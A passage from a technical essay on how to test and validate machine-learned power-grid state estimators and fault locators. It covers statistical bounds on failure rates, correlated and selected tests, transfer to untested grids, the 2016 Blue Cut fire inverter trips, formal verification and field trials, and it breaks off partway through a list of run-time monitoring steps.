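| 0.9 | 37 | 83 | 3.5% |

Cutting more windows soon stops helping, because the equivalent number cannot exceed the number of events divided by $\rho$. Using all 25 PMUs of Karabulut and colleagues would give 25 times as many windows, but with the same correlations, the equivalent number of 615 would rise only to 743, and the equivalent number of 83 would not change.

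A test without failures cannot be used to estimate $\rho$, because every window has the same result. It is therefore safer to count events rather than windows, and to treat an event as failed if the estimator violates the claim at any point during it. This also avoids an ambiguity in per-window failure rates. If 1% of windows fail, they could be all the windows in 1% of the events, or they could be spread across as many as 41% of the events.

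Software engineers also have to choose what to count as one test. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision by a vehicle's safety monitor rather than each sensor sample. They concede that successive decisions may be linked, so independence is at best an approximation. They also argue for logging false alarms and missed dangers separately, because a log that records only "failure" can lead even a cautious assessor to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

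Faults can be correlated too. The 75 faults occur at 25 locations, under three loads at each. If the claim concerns new locations and the correlation $\rho$ between faults at the same location is 0.5, the design effect is 2, so the 75 faults provide about as much information as 38 independent ones.

### Random seeds and folds

Many papers train a model several times with different random seeds and report the spread of the scores. Suppose five training runs all miss the same 2 of 20 test faults. Every run scores 90%, so the spread is zero, yet 2 failures in 20 faults are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). More seeds would not lower that limit, because the test would still contain only 20 faults.

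Cross-validation folds are a little more informative, because each fold has different test faults. But in five-fold cross-validation, any two models share three-quarters of their training data, so their scores are not independent, and five scores are too few to estimate the spread well. It is better to resample whole events from the test set many times, with replacement, and recompute the score each time. This works only if the estimator fails on some test events. Otherwise, every resample gives a perfect score, and the tester has to use the bound above.

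### Drawing the test faults

The bound assumes that the tester draws faults independently from the distribution the claim is about. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini set the same condition for software by requiring test cases to be statistically representative of operational use.

Independence is easier to defend for simulated faults than for most software tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider it reasonable when demands on a system are rare and both the system and its surroundings reset between them. A simulation that restarts for each fault resets both, provided that the tester also resets any estimator that keeps information from earlier faults. Independence is harder to defend for faults recorded in the field. One storm can cause a dozen short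 circuits on the same line under nearly the same load, and for most purposes these count as far fewer than twelve independent faults.

Whether software runs can count as random trials has been controversial. An annex to the safety standard IEC 61508 treats them that way, and according to *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, assessors of British nuclear protection software have used the approach successfully. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* argues against it. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replies to two such critics, Daniels and Tudor, that their counterexamples break the conditions the method requires. For a grid test, the question is then whether the tester chose the faults in a way that meets those conditions.

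Evenly spaced faults don't meet the conditions. Suppose a tester places faults at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each line and varies the load to produce 299 test faults. The estimator fails on every fault in the last tenth of a line and on no others, so it passes every test. The formula gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, but the true rate is 10% if faults are spread evenly along the lines. Testing more loads at the same positions would lower the bound further, while the true rate would still be 10%.

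A small change repairs this. The tester divides the line into $n$ equal segments and draws one random position in each. If $p_i$ is the failure rate in segment $i$ and $p$ is their average, the chance of no failures is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i) \le (1-p)^n,$$

because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. The bound therefore still holds, and the faults cover the whole line.

Hand-picked faults are harder to correct for. A tester who picks the worst faults they can think of may find weaknesses quickly, but the formula doesn't apply to a set chosen this way, because the model's weak points may be where no engineer would look. Such faults are best listed and scored separately.

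### Weighting by frequency and consequence

Simulated datasets often contain equal numbers of each fault type, although most real faults are single-phase. Suppose we are comparing two estimators, 80% of faults in service are single-phase, and a failure on any other type costs ten times as much as a failure on a single-phase fault.

| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on single-phase faults | 6% | 2% |
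| Failure rate on other faults | 2% | 8% |
| Overall rate, equal numbers of each | 4% | 5% |
| Overall rate, weighted by frequency | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Cost per 100 faults, in single-phase failures | 8.8 | 17.6 |

A does better than B in the balanced test and causes less damage, but B fails less often in service. Only B meets a claim that the estimator will fail on at most 5% of faults in service.

Weighting also changes the bound. Suppose 80% of faults in service are single-phase, and an estimator passes 150 single-phase and 150 other faults. Treating them as 300 draws from service would give a bound of 1.0% on the failure rate. But the results are also compatible with a failure rate of 2.0% on single-phase faults and none on the others, so the correct bound for service is 1.6%. If the tester weights failures by cost, and failures on the other faults cost ten times as much, those faults carry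 more total weight than single-phase faults and should make up more than two-thirds of the test.

### Reusing a test set and choosing the best of many models

The bound is for one model, fixed before the test. If a tester tries $M$ models on the same faults and keeps one that passes, the chance of accepting a model whose failure rate exceeds $p$ can be as high as $M(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

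$$p \le 1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{M}\right)^{1/n}.$$

To support a claim that the failure rate is at most 5%, a single model must handle 59 faults without a failure, the best of 20 models must handle 117, and the best of 660 must handle 185. The full search by Falas and colleagues covers 660 networks. Correcting for the choice of the best model is easy when faults are plentiful, but it makes a small test useless. If 660 networks each failed on half of all faults, independently of one another, about 82 would still get all three faults right in a three-fault test.

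Reusing a test set after changing the model has a similar effect. If the developers learn only whether each version passed, and stop at the first pass, each version counts as one more model. After ten rejected versions, the eleventh needs 106 faults rather than 59. If the developers see which faults the model failed on, they can adjust it to those faults, and there is no such simple count. The faults have in effect become training data, so the next version needs a new test set.

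A retrained estimator needs to be tested on the full number of independent faults again. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a software repair may introduce a new fault of unknown severity, and that running the program for a long time without failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. Retraining a neural network changes all its weights at once, so passing a test before retraining is weak evidence about the model afterwards.

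### The limits of testing for very low failure rates

Some systems need more tests than anyone can run. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight computer that may fail with a probability of $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of about $10^{10}$ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

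Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a program has run for a time $t_0$ without failure. If the observer had no prior opinion, the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t},$$

which is one half at $t = t_0$. A thousand hours without failure give even odds of another thousand. To get a median of $10^9$ hours from testing alone, the observer would have to watch for $10^9$ hours. With only a thousand hours of testing and a target of a million, they find that the observer essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start.

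How much this matters for a grid estimator depends on the kind of failure. Butler and Finelli also calculate test times for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the same target takes 16 days. They consider this exception of little use because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody has to check each answer. Simulated faults largely avoid both problems, since the simulator supplies the right answer. Showing that an estimator fails on fewer than one fault in a million takes about three million simulated faults, or 35 days of computing at one second each.

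That shortcut isn't available for false alarms if the evidence has to come from service. An estimator that runs 30 times a second makes nearly a billion decisions a year. To show that it raises fewer than one false alarm per line in ten years, a utility needs about 30 years of records from a single line with no false alarms. A hundred lines would together provide 30 years of records in under four months, but this works only if the false alarms on different lines have separate causes.

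In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), published eighteen years after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They wrote that fast computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, so other doubts had become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are trustworthy. If a simulator models arcs wrongly, testing three million faults instead of three thousand will not correct the false assurance it gives.

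### Prior evidence and importance sampling

One reply to the classic argument is that nobody starts from ignorance. An assessor may have good reasons to trust an estimator before the test, and Bayesian inference combines these with the results. But it needs a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, and an assessor who supplies one usually adds assumptions that no evidence supports. Conservative Bayesian inference, which began with *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs and uses the most pessimistic distribution that agrees with them.

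Suppose the assessor's only belief is that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$, and the claim is that it is at most a larger value $b$. The most pessimistic distribution puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$. After $n$ faults without failure, the probability that the claim is true is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

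With $b$ = 0.1% and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01%, an assessor who starts out 90% sure needs 830 faults to become 95% sure. One who starts at 50% needs 3,270, more than the 2,995 that the ordinary bound requires. The two methods' counts are not strictly comparable, because the Bayesian 95% is a probability that the claim is true. Prior evidence reduces testing only when it is already strong, so under this reply much of the proof must come from whatever justifies $\theta$.

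Early versions of this method dealt with tests without failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that AI systems do fail in operation, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) presents a version that handles rare failures. Salako and Zhao also allow for doubt about independence. They find that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support the same claim. Surprisingly, a test without failures can sometimes justify less confidence than one with a few. A plausible reason is that a perfect record might come from tests that are all alike, while isolated failures are evidence that the tests differ.

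Another reply is importance sampling, which tests rare, difficult faults more often than they occur and then corrects for this. If $f(x)$ is the probability of fault $x$ in service and $g(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\, F_i ,$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if the estimator fails on fault $i$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1% of faults have a resistance above 100 ohms, and the estimator fails on a tenth of these and on no others, so its failure rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 faults drawn as they occur in service, the tester expects one failure, and the standard error is 0.1%, as large as the failure rate. If half of the 1,000 test faults have a high resistance, the tester expects 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.02, and the standard error falls to 0.014%. Ordinary sampling would need about 53,000 faults to achieve the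 same standard error.

That precision depends on knowing $f$. If high-resistance faults actually make up 3% of the total, the failure rate is 0.3%, and simulating more faults would not reveal the error in $f$. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need validated simulation models or detailed prior information.

It also depends on guessing correctly where the estimator fails. Only 500 of the faults in this test have a low resistance, so even if the estimator passes all of them, it could still fail on up to 0.6% of low-resistance faults, which make up 99% of faults in service. If it had passed 1,000 faults sampled as they occur in service, the upper bound on its overall failure rate would have been 0.3%. A tester who wants to bound the overall failure rate, and not just measure a known weakness, therefore needs many low-resistance faults in the test.

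## Judging whether results carry over to untested conditions and real grids

Suppose a fault locator trained on faults below 10 ohms handles 299 randomly drawn faults of 10 to 50 ohms without a failure. With 95% confidence, it fails on at most 1% of faults in that range, but this is little evidence of how it would perform on a 300-ohm fault through a tree. Extending the result to untested conditions requires an additional assumption about how they relate to the tested ones.

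One such premise is that the rule that gave correct answers in the test also gives correct answers elsewhere. For example, fault resistance cancels out of the conventional two-ended locator's formula, so with exact inputs the formula is as valid at 300 ohms as at 10. With a learned estimator, we usually don't know which rule the training produced.

Another premise is bounded sensitivity. If the error $E$ can grow by at most $K$ for each unit of distance between a tested condition $c$ and an untested one $c'$, then

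$$E(c') \le E(c) + K\,|c' - c| .$$

The difficulty is that $K$ has to hold all the way to $c'$, while the test measures it only in the tested range. In the earlier one-circuit example, an estimator infers the fault resistance $R$ from the voltage magnitude, and the sensitivity of the correct answer is

$$\frac{dR}{d|V|} = \frac{0.1}{(1-|V|^2)^{3/2}} .$$

A voltage error of 0.001 p.u. shifts the answer by 0.0003 p.u. for a fault of 0.1 p.u., but by 0.013 p.u. for a fault of 0.5 p.u., 47 times as much. The two-ended locator has the same problem to a lesser degree, as a clock error of 10 microseconds moves its answer by 80 metres for a 10-ohm fault and by 2.4 kilometres for a 300-ohm fault. Even a correct formula therefore needs a limit on its sensitivity.

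The remaining option is resemblance, the premise that the tested conditions are a fair sample of those in the claim. This is easiest to defend for new loads or new fault positions, because a tester can draw those at random, and much harder to defend for whole grids. An estimator that passes on four withheld grids could still fail on up to 53% of all grids, even if the four were a random sample, and in practice testers usually use whichever grids are public.

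### The domain-adaptation bound

Machine-learning theory has a well-known result on this question. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, consider a model $h$ that gives yes-or-no answers. The source $S$ is the set of conditions with known answers, and the target $T$ is where the model will be used. If $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong answers, then

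$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda .$$

The divergence $d$ measures how different the inputs look to models of the same class as $h$. For each pair of models in the class, take the difference between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest such difference. The joint-error term is

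$$\lambda = \min_{h'} \left[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\right],$$

the lowest combined error that any single model in the class can achieve on both.

A held-out test on source conditions measures $\varepsilon_S$. A utility can estimate $d$ from unlabelled field measurements because $d$ depends only on inputs. But $\lambda$ also depends on the correct answers in the target conditions, which a test on other conditions doesn't provide. A utility that had those answers could score the model directly, without the bound.

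In the one-circuit example, $\lambda$ can account for the entire bound. A fault counts as severe if its resistance is below 0.1 p.u. With both parallel lines in service, severe faults are those that leave a voltage below 0.71 p.u., so a model that uses this threshold has zero source error. With one line out, the reactance doubles and the correct threshold falls to 0.45 p.u. If the voltages during faults are spread evenly between 0 and 1 p.u. in both cases, the divergence is also zero because the inputs have the same distribution. But with one line out, the model is wrong for every voltage between 0.45 and 0.71 p.u., which is 26% of faults. No other threshold has a lower combined error, so $\lambda$ is also 26%.

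The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If the source contains only voltages below 0.71 p.u. and the target only voltages above it, half the divergence is 1, so the bound allows an error of 100% or more, even for a model that has learned the circuit's formula and would be right every time. The bound is more useful for identifying what a tester has to assume than for calculating a failure rate.

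### Equal scores from different models

Even if some model in the class would work in both conditions, training may not find it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on ordinary held-out data. An arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, may determine which one it returns.

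Their simplest example is forecasting an epidemic from its first weeks. Infections at first grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. Infections grow at 0.2 per day for a disease with $\beta = 0.3$ per day and $D = 10$ days, and also for one with $\beta = 0.7$ per day and $D = 2$ days, so the early data cannot distinguish them. But in the standard model, 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and less than 5% at the peak of the second.

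D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem with real data. They built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from slightly different sets of genetic markers. The models all did about equally well on British test subjects, but their scores varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Choosing the model with the best British score was therefore little better than choosing at random for people from other backgrounds.

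The doctoral thesis *Application of Synthetically Trained Neural State Estimation to Real-World Distribution Grids* (Oberließen, 2025) reports the same effect in a grid estimator. Oberließen trained a neural network on simulated data, tested it on readings from the real grid, and repeated the whole procedure 20 times. The scores on simulated data barely changed, but at some buses the share of field estimates within 0.5% of the measured voltage differed by nearly 30 percentage points between repetitions. The average error at the same bus could almost double.

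Retraining with new seeds is a useful diagnostic, although it adds no faults to the test set. A tester can train the model ten times, check that the ordinary scores agree, and compare the ten models on each withheld condition. If their results vary widely on a condition, the training data do not determine how the model behaves there. The utility then has to test the exact model it will install, because results from another training run may not apply.

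A narrow spread is weaker evidence, because models that agree can all be wrong. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the training data favour a rule that is wrong in the new conditions. After the line outage in the previous example, every well-trained model would use the old threshold and make the same mistakes.

### When built-in physics still holds

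Physical laws seem to offer the shared mechanism that a learned estimator lacks. Sadric and colleagues write that building physical knowledge, such as Kirchhoff's laws and the power-flow equations, into a model improves generalisation and reduces the need for training data. This is a reasonable expectation for new loads, because the same network equations hold at any load as long as the list of lines is correct. A fault, however, changes some of these equations.

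| Built-in equation | While the fault lasts | After breakers open the line |
|---|---|---|
| Currents into a bus sum to zero | Holds if the sum includes the fault current | Holds |
| $I = YV$ with the pre-fault admittance matrix $Y$ | Wrong at the faulted bus, or at both ends of a faulted line | Wrong at both ends of the open line |
| No net power at buses without customers | Wrong if the fault is at such a bus | Holds |
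| The three phases are balanced | Wrong except in three-phase faults | Roughly holds |
| Each measurement window contains one steady sine wave | Wrong at the start of the fault, and while the current has a large offset | Wrong until a full window has passed |

A fault at one bus of a 118-bus grid leaves the equations for the other 117 buses correct, so a model that uses those equations still has valid information about most of the grid.

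However, the incorrect equation can cause large errors if the model must satisfy it exactly. In the one-circuit example with a fault of 0.1 p.u., a perfect voltmeter at the unloaded bus reads 0.71 p.u. An estimator that forces the power at this bus to zero must return 1.00 p.u., whatever the voltmeter reads. A model without any physics could have copied the correct reading.

Correct equations may also rule out few estimates. For any set of voltages, $I = YV$ gives currents that are physically consistent with them, so an estimate can obey the network equations and still be wrong at every bus. The equations rule out an estimate only where measurements or other knowledge limit the currents or powers. Where meters are scarce, the estimator still relies on the load patterns in its training data, which circuit laws don't determine. The physics term of Falas and others is an even weaker check because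 it needs the true voltages.

Physical equations support extrapolation best when they include the fault, as the two-ended locator's do. A learned estimator could also include a fault path of unknown size and position in its equations, but it would need enough measurements to determine both.

To test whether physical equations help, a tester should train the same network with and without them, then compare the errors before, during and after each fault. If the advantage disappears during the fault, that would suggest the equations helped only while they described the grid correctly. The comparison should also show how much retrained models differ from one another. Oberließen suggests that penalising violations of the power-flow equations might reduce the differences between his repetitions, but he did not test this.

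### Tests on real measurements

Most evidence about learned estimators comes from simulations, which may differ from the real grid. In the earlier review of 119 protection studies by Oelhaf and colleagues, only 19 (16.0%) used real-world data. This is partly because the correct answers are rarely known for real grids.

Oberließen partly solved this problem. He simulated a 20-kilovolt grid with 48 buses, 19 of them metered, using the operator's records of lines, households, solar panels and heating systems. Some of those records were probably out of date. He then hid the readings from one metered bus, trained a neural network on simulated data to estimate the voltage there from the other meters, and compared its estimates with the hidden readings from 2023. Repeating this for each metered bus gave a field test without new instruments. The test relies on the assumption that metered buses resemble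 unmetered ones.

The table gives the share of voltage estimates within 0.5% of the reference value, which is the true voltage in the simulation and the meter reading in the field. The WLS estimator used load profiles and weather data to fill in for missing meters.

| Test data | Neural network | WLS |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no noise | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated, with noise | 100% | 94% |
| Field readings | About 90% | All but a few outliers |
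| Field readings, with extra noise | Over 90% | Over 90%, slightly better |

On noisy simulated data, the neural network's average error was 70% lower than that of WLS, but this advantage disappeared in the field. The simulation therefore predicted neither the ranking of the two methods nor the size of their errors.

The field comparison may somewhat favor WLS. Oberließen describes hiding a bus as a step in training, and WLS has no training, so it is unclear whether the reading used for testing was also hidden from WLS. In a separate test with fewer meters, he scored both methods at buses whose meters he had hidden, and the neural network did better. With meters at only 5% of buses, about 89% of the network's estimates were within 0.5%, compared with roughly 60% for WLS.

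The meters are also an imperfect reference, as their specification allows errors of up to 1%. If the errors are normally distributed and three standard deviations equal 1%, even a perfect estimate would differ from the reading by more than 0.5% in 13% of cases. Neighbouring meters agreed more closely than this, so the random noise was probably smaller, but systematic errors remained. At one of the buses with the most variable results, the measured voltage was higher than at the neighbouring buses, even though they supplied it with power. The network's lower estimate was more plausible, and a wrong transformer ratio in the records probably caused the high reading. Some of the network's apparent failures may therefore be errors in the reference.

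A simple baseline would have made the 90% figure easier to judge. At least 90% of the measured voltages were within 1.36% of the voltage at the main substation, so an estimator could get fairly close by reporting the substation voltage everywhere. In simulation, the network's greatest strength was estimating voltage angles and line loading. The field data could not confirm this because the angle readings were not properly synchronised and there were no current measurements on the lines.

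A test on the Swiss transmission grid also found larger errors with real data. *Accurate Data-Based State Estimation from Power Loads Inference in Electric Power Grids* uses linear regression to infer the five largest loads from all the others. It reports error as a fraction of each load's standard deviation, so always guessing the average would score about 1. The error was below about 0.05 on synthetic Swiss data and about 0.25 on real data from January and July 2015. The regression therefore left at most about 0.25% of the variance unexplained on the synthetic data and about 6% on the real data.

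The paper attributes the gap to noise and to having a tenth as much training data. But in its experiment with synthetic Swiss data, more training data did not reduce the error for five missing loads. The smallest training set in that experiment had about 1,400 samples, similar to two months of hourly data. Noise, or a difference between real and synthetic load patterns, is therefore a more likely explanation than the amount of data.

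The regression for the real grid appears to have been trained on real data too, so this did not test whether a model trained on simulations works in the field. The paper also reports that errors in line flows rarely exceeded 10%, but its "true" and estimated flows both come from the same network model, the former using true loads and the latter inferred loads. An error in that model, such as a wrong line status, would affect both and could go unnoticed.

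Both studies are good evidence that simulated scores can be too optimistic in normal operation, but neither involved faults, so they do not show how over-optimistic the scores would be during a short circuit.

### The Blue Cut fire

An event in California shows what can happen when an estimator operates during real faults. Solar plants feed the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. Each inverter has a phase-locked loop, a conventional algorithm that tracks the angle of the grid voltage and estimates the frequency from how fast the angle changes. If the frequency falls too far, the inverter disconnects.

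On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut fire reached a major transmission corridor in southern California and caused 15 line faults. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation investigated why solar plants had stopped producing power. Its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) states that all 15 faults cleared normally, with roughly the same duration and magnitude. Eleven caused no loss of solar power, and the other four had very different effects.

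| Time | Fault type | Duration (cycles) | Solar power lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:45 | Phase to phase | 2.49 | 1,178 |
| 14:04 | One phase to ground | 2.93 | 234 |
| 15:13 | One phase to ground | 3.45 | 311 |
| 15:19 | One phase to ground | 3.05 | 30 |

The 11:45 fault itself did not disconnect any of the plants. About 700 megawatts disconnected because inverters calculated a frequency below 57 hertz, although the western grid's frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. Most of the other losses came from inverters that paused because the voltage was low, as their owners had set them to do.

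The frequency error arose because a fault can shift the voltage angle almost instantly and distort the wave. If an algorithm measures the frequency over a time $T$ and the angle jumps by $\Delta\theta$ degrees, the apparent change in frequency is

$$\Delta f = \frac{\Delta\theta}{360^\circ \times T} .$$

The inverters were set to disconnect after 10 milliseconds below 57 hertz. Over that time, a backward jump of 11° in phase angle makes 60 hertz look like 57. This calculation is rough because real phase-locked loops filter the signal, but it shows why a small jump was enough to trigger a disconnection. The algorithm relied on the angle changing smoothly, as it does in normal operation but not at the start of a fault.

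The event also shows how hard it is to judge whether faults are alike. The 11:45 fault was much like the others in duration and magnitude, but it joined two phases. NERC explains that such faults cause larger angle jumps because the two phase voltages pull towards each other. A tester using only faults to ground could have badly underestimated the problem. However, the later losses might have been larger if three plants had not still been holding back 400 megawatts after the first event.

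These failures also happened on other days. NERC lists eleven solar losses during faults between August 2016 and May 2017, including the four above. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) describes more losses during another fire in October 2017, and its *April and May 2018 Fault-Induced Solar PV Resource Disturbances Report* (2019) describes others in spring 2018.

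The inverters had to pass certification tests before installation, but those tests drew heavily on a standard for small generators on distribution networks, and these plants fed the transmission grid. Manufacturers found the error only after the fault, when they played waveforms recorded at substations during it back into their inverters. One inverter model calculated a frequency far below the true one. Its manufacturer agreed to make the inverters wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency, much longer than the 42 milliseconds the fault lasted. The delay stops a brief misreading from disconnecting the plant but doesn't make the frequency estimate more accurate.

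The same kind of replay would work for a learned estimator that uses waveforms, and it needs no simulator. It is worth running separately on every design, because passing the same certification did not guarantee that inverters would behave alike during a fault. The investigation covered equipment from ten manufacturers, according to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018), but the report on the fire attributes the frequency error in the replay to one particular inverter model.

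## Adding other evidence and safeguards before deployment

A held-out test covers only the faults it includes, and it usually runs the model on an ordinary computer rather than on the equipment a utility would install. A utility can add evidence by searching for failures between the test faults, proving limits on the model's output, testing the actual device, and running it alongside the existing estimator. Some errors will still occur in service, so the installed system also needs a way to detect a bad estimate and replace it.

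### Searching for failures

An automated search varies the properties of simulated faults to look for ones the estimator handles badly. For the repair-crew claim, these properties would include the fault's position, resistance and onset angle, the load, and the clock error, each within the declared operating range. The program simulates a batch of faults, scores the estimator on each, generates new faults similar to those with the worst scores, and repeats.

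Suppose an estimator fails only in a region that contains 0.1% of the faults in the range. A thousand randomly chosen faults have a 37% chance of all missing that region. A search that follows rising error may find the region with far fewer simulations if the error grows gradually towards it. But if the error stays small right up to the region's edge, there is no increase to follow, and the search may do no better than random sampling.

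As with hand-picked faults, a search that finds no failures gives no bound on the failure rate. Finding one failure also doesn't refute a claim that the estimator fails on at most 5% of faults, so the tester should then sample at random around that failure to see how large the failing region is.

Some searches alter the measurements directly instead of simulating a new fault. The correct answer may then change too, so the tester has to recalculate it before counting a changed output as an error.

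Developers often train the estimator further on the failures they find. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025), for example, adds each failing case and several neighbouring ones to the training set. This may fix the weakness, but only testing on new faults can show whether it did.

### Proving limits on a network's output

Formal verification covers every input in a stated region, including the ones between test points. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, presented what they believed was the first such framework for power systems. Their neural networks classified operating points as safe or unsafe. For a point classified as safe, they asked whether any input within a distance $\epsilon$ could change the answer:

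$$\min_{x}\; \left(y_{\text{safe}} - y_{\text{unsafe}}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_{\text{ref}}\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

Here $x$ is the network's input and the two $y$ values are its outputs. If the minimum is positive, no input in the region changes the classification. Each neuron in these networks returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so one yes-or-no variable can represent which case applies. The minimization then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which standard solvers can handle. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis applied the method to grids of 9, 14 and 162 buses.

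One hundred neurons have $2^{100}$ combinations of active and inactive, so newer methods calculate a guaranteed bound on the minimum instead of the exact value. For example, a network of two neurons can compute $|x|$ by adding $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(-x,0)$. For $x$ between −1 and 1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest method bounds the sum by 2, although the true maximum is 1. Splitting the region at zero gives the correct bound of 1 in both halves, because only one neuron is active in each.

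The verifier α,β-CROWN combines tighter bounds with such splitting. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can process tens of thousands of subregions at once on a graphics processor. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) uses the verifier to check control decisions under uncertain loads and renewable generation.

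Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, studied much larger grids, with 57 to 793 buses. Their networks take the loads and predict the cheapest operating point that stays within the grid's limits. They added bounds on the worst violation of those limits to the training objective. They then verified the trained networks by obtaining a guaranteed upper bound, possibly above zero, on the size of each violation.

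One of their two designs returns the voltage at every bus, as a state estimator does, but it receives all the loads and has no noisy meters to deal with. For an estimator, the useful property would be

$$\left| f_b\big(h(x) + e\big) - x_b \right| \le \tau \quad \text{for all } x \in X \text{ and } e \in E,$$

where $f_b$ is the estimated voltage at bus $b$, $x_b$ is the true one, $\tau$ is the tolerance, and $X$ and $E$ are the permitted ranges of states and measurement errors. With PMU phasors, $h$ is only a matrix, which a verifier can include.

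This proof can work only where the measurements determine the answer. If a grid has few PMUs, two states in $X$ can give identical readings but differ by more than $2\tau$ at bus $b$. Then no estimator can satisfy the property, even one that is accurate under realistic loads. The tester could restrict $X$ to states that realistic loads produce, but calculating those states requires an iterative power-flow solver. Giraud and colleagues explain that bound propagation cannot pass through such a solver, which is why it doesn't apply to their other design.

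A weaker property is easier to prove, for example that a 1% change in any reading moves the estimate by at most 0.005 p.u. This property limits the effect of measurement errors but doesn't show that the original estimate was right. Both proofs apply only to the network equations and inputs they include. A proof for the intact grid doesn't cover a short circuit, because the fault adds a current path that $h$ omits.

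### Testing the actual device

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a simulator calculates the grid's voltages and currents in real time and feeds them to the device being tested through amplifiers or as digital messages. The device's commands go back to the simulator, so if the device opens a breaker, the simulated currents change. This exposes delays, rounding errors and software faults that are absent when the trained model runs alone. A relay's processor may be too slow to meet a time limit that a workstation met easily.

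Running in real time limits how many faults can be tested. At ten seconds per fault, 2,995 faults take just over eight hours, and three million take almost a year. A practical plan is to run a random subset of the held-out faults on the device and compare its outputs with the model's outputs from the earlier software test. A difference points to a problem in the installation, while agreement means the results of the larger software test probably apply to the device too.

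The simulator can still be wrong in the same way in both tests. Replaying recorded waveforms, as inverter manufacturers did after the Blue Cut fire, avoids that problem, but a recording can't respond to the device's actions.

### Running beside the existing estimator

In trial operation, the new estimator receives live measurements and logs its outputs while the grid still runs on the existing system. The trial includes real instruments, message delays and switching. It also includes thousands of hours without faults, which can be used to count false alarms.

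A comparison on recorded data is an easier first step. *Machine Learning Based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Transmission Systems* (Farantatos, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports one from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility in the south-eastern United States. Their neural network estimated the voltages at nearly 1,500 buses from PMU data.

| | Target | Trained for the current network configuration | Trained for an earlier one, then updated |
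|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage magnitude error | Below 0.1% | 0.212% | 0.228% |
| Voltage angle error | Below 0.5° | 1.26° | 1.29° |

Updating the older model worked almost as well as training a new one, but both models had errors more than twice the target. Farantatos and colleagues nevertheless call the results satisfactory given the limited PMU coverage. If the utility had set the targets as acceptance limits, both models would have failed.

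The test data were 300 readings, taken once a second over five minutes of one August afternoon. They probably amount to about one independent test condition. The true state was unknown, so the reference was presumably the existing estimator's solution for 2:30 that afternoon. That solution is the last of the 70 snapshots that Farantatos and colleagues assign to this network configuration. If they fitted the training loads to all 70 snapshots, the reference influenced the training data.

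A disagreement between two estimators does not show which is wrong. In 2003, MISO's existing estimator had the wrong line status. The tester should decide before the trial how to settle disagreements. For fault locators, the repair crew can often settle them by finding the damage.

Even a long trial contains few faults. A line with two faults a year would take about 30 years to record the 59 faults needed to support a 5% failure limit. A trial therefore provides much better evidence about false alarms, missing data and switching than about accuracy during faults. The utility should save the raw measurements from every fault to replay them through later versions of the estimator.

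### Checking each estimate in service

A run-time monitor can use the following steps.

1. Check time stamps, missing channels and impossible values, and obtain the current list of lines in service.
2. Compare the readings with the training data, both one by one and in combination.
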